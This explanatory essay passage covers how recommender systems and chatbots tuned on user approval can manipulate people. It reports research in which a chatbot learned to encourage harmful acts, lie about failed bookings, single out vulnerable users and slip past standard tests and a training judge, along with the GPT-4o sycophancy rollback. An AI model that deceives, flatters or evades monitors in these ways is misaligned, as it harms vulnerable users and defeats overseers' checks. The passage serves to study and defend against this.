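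Somebody also has to decide what to protect. When Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to Krueger's news simulation, they treated users' interests as delicate but let the system influence users' loyalty, because a service may earn loyalty by giving good recommendations. That choice is debatable because, as TikTok's "habit moment" shows, a service can also build loyalty through habits that people wish they didn't have. This version of the objective would still reward it for doing so.

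### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the news simulation 100 times with selection based on path-specific scores. All three ways of filling in users' tastes reduced the drift in their interests compared with ordinary selection. The networks lost little accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing the networks' learning, but later made them more accurate and caused more drift. It also weakens the incentive without removing it, because each network eventually returns to a population it has already influenced.

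But users' interests still drifted under the path-specific scores. In this simulation, people always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. Without the incentive, selection no longer favoured networks for changing users' interests, but every recommendation still changed them.

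Whether removing the incentive to manipulate something is enough depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. If political beliefs are stable in this sense, removing the incentive to manipulate them may be enough. But suppose the content a person finds most interesting, given their current views, is also the content most likely to radicalise them. A recommender designed only to interest them today would then radicalise them as a side effect, even with no reward for doing so.

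Farquhar and colleagues say that examples can prove a system unstable but that proving one stable seems hard, so an operator that adopts a path-specific objective should keep measuring its users. The operator should not overcorrect by rewarding the recommender for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer no incentive either to change people or to keep them the same.

### How a hidden monitor leaks

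Even if the operator keeps its sleep survey out of the recommender's inputs and training, the survey becomes a target once staff use it to decide which versions to launch. Each decision passes on a little information about which recommendations produce good survey answers. Repeated use also makes the survey's results statistically less reliable, as with any held-out metric.

Optimisation can affect a monitor's readings even if nobody looks at them, because they may be correlated with something the operator optimises. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of its feed and launches the one with the most likes. That version will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in likes. If likes have a correlation of 0.6 with scores on a hidden satisfaction survey, the chosen version's survey score will on average be 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average.

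Likes and survey answers may agree because both reflect better recommendations, in which case users have gained. But they may also agree because both respond to flattery, and then the survey can seem to confirm the company's choice when it only has the same flaw as the likes. Hiding the survey from the recommender does not fix this. As in a varied audit, the company needs a monitor with different weaknesses from the signal it optimises.

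### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Companies can tune chatbots on users' approval much as they tune recommender systems, although chatbots write their answers instead of choosing items from a catalogue. Chatbots also allow more direct tests, because researchers can train a model on a chosen reward and then read its responses to different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, mainly with a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training.

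Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to please:

- When users in therapy-style conversations wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs, it encouraged them.
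- When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of it.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users expressed political opinions, it agreed strongly, however extreme they were.

Training had a similar effect on three models from another family, including one over three times as large.

Real people in such conversations would often reward honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement and to give the others appropriate advice. It could recognise them from character notes that described them as easily led. In a further experiment, where half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in a favourite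 colour, the model learned to use the colour to tell the two groups apart.

Any monitor that relies on averages will have difficulty detecting this pattern. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the pattern, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

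Keeping information from the model helps a little. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't adapt to them individually. But it soon learns about users from their side of the conversation. When vulnerable users and other users began with identical messages and differed only in how they replied, the model gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

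### Adding a judge to the training

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

The other remedy was a judge, a second language model that discarded harmful conversations before training. The researchers tested four versions, including one that followed a set of written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. The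 steering was harder to detect, even though the judge could see the booking error and had instructions to treat hiding it as deception.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

The chatbot never received the judge's verdicts, so the judge was a hidden monitor by the weakest definition. But its verdicts determined what the model learned from, so training could reinforce any behaviour that pleased users and that the judge missed. An operator that wants an independent check on such a model needs another judge that has different blind spots and takes no part in training. Reading the model's written reasoning can also help, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

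The simulated conditions were artificial. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and people who took the risky action then had a good experience. Williams and colleagues set out to show that harmful behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it would emerge among real users.

The experiments are also weak evidence of user shaping. The model exploited the way users gave ratings, and the researchers avoided the term "tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in people. When they trained for up to ten steps instead of one or two, training became unstable and the model did not become significantly more harmful. They attributed this to the limits of their method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

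### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months later, something similar happened with a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

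The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's standard tests had generally looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

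Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of new versions of ChatGPT on users, and the winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, people preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. But the rate at which people returned had become an important measure at the company, and OpenAI released HH.

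Users' approval therefore influenced the model both in training and in the choice of HH. Removing the thumbs-up reward would have ended only the influence in training, and neither account includes how much each contributed.

The testers noticed something that the other checks had missed, partly because the testers were not measuring approval. But their judgement was easy to overrule because it came from a small group and produced no number to compare with the A/B results.

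The episode is better evidence of a Goodhart effect than of user shaping. HH won its tests before most users had tried it, and many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as it reached them. These users had evidently not learned to enjoy it, although people who complain in public may not be typical users.

### Long-term satisfaction and small groups of users

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but like a long A/B test, it also gives the system time to shape its users. Someone who has come to depend on constant reassurance may report high satisfaction after six months, and rewarding that answer would create the incentive to shape users that a myopic system is supposed to avoid.

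Satisfaction averages also provide little information about the people at greatest risk. After releasing a new default model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this would be 560,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But even if all of them lowered their rating of the service from 5 out of 5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.003. To detect harm to such a group, a company has to look for it specifically.

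OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. Because these tests now help to decide which versions people get, they are no longer fully independent. A test that only blocks bad versions feeds less information into that decision than a score that teams try to maximise, since exceeding the required standard gives a version no advantage. But a model that flatters people in a way the tests don't cover will still pass, so the company also needs testers who can object to problems that nobody thought to test for.

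Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Any team choosing between versions with that goal would again have reason to prefer one that people found hard to leave.
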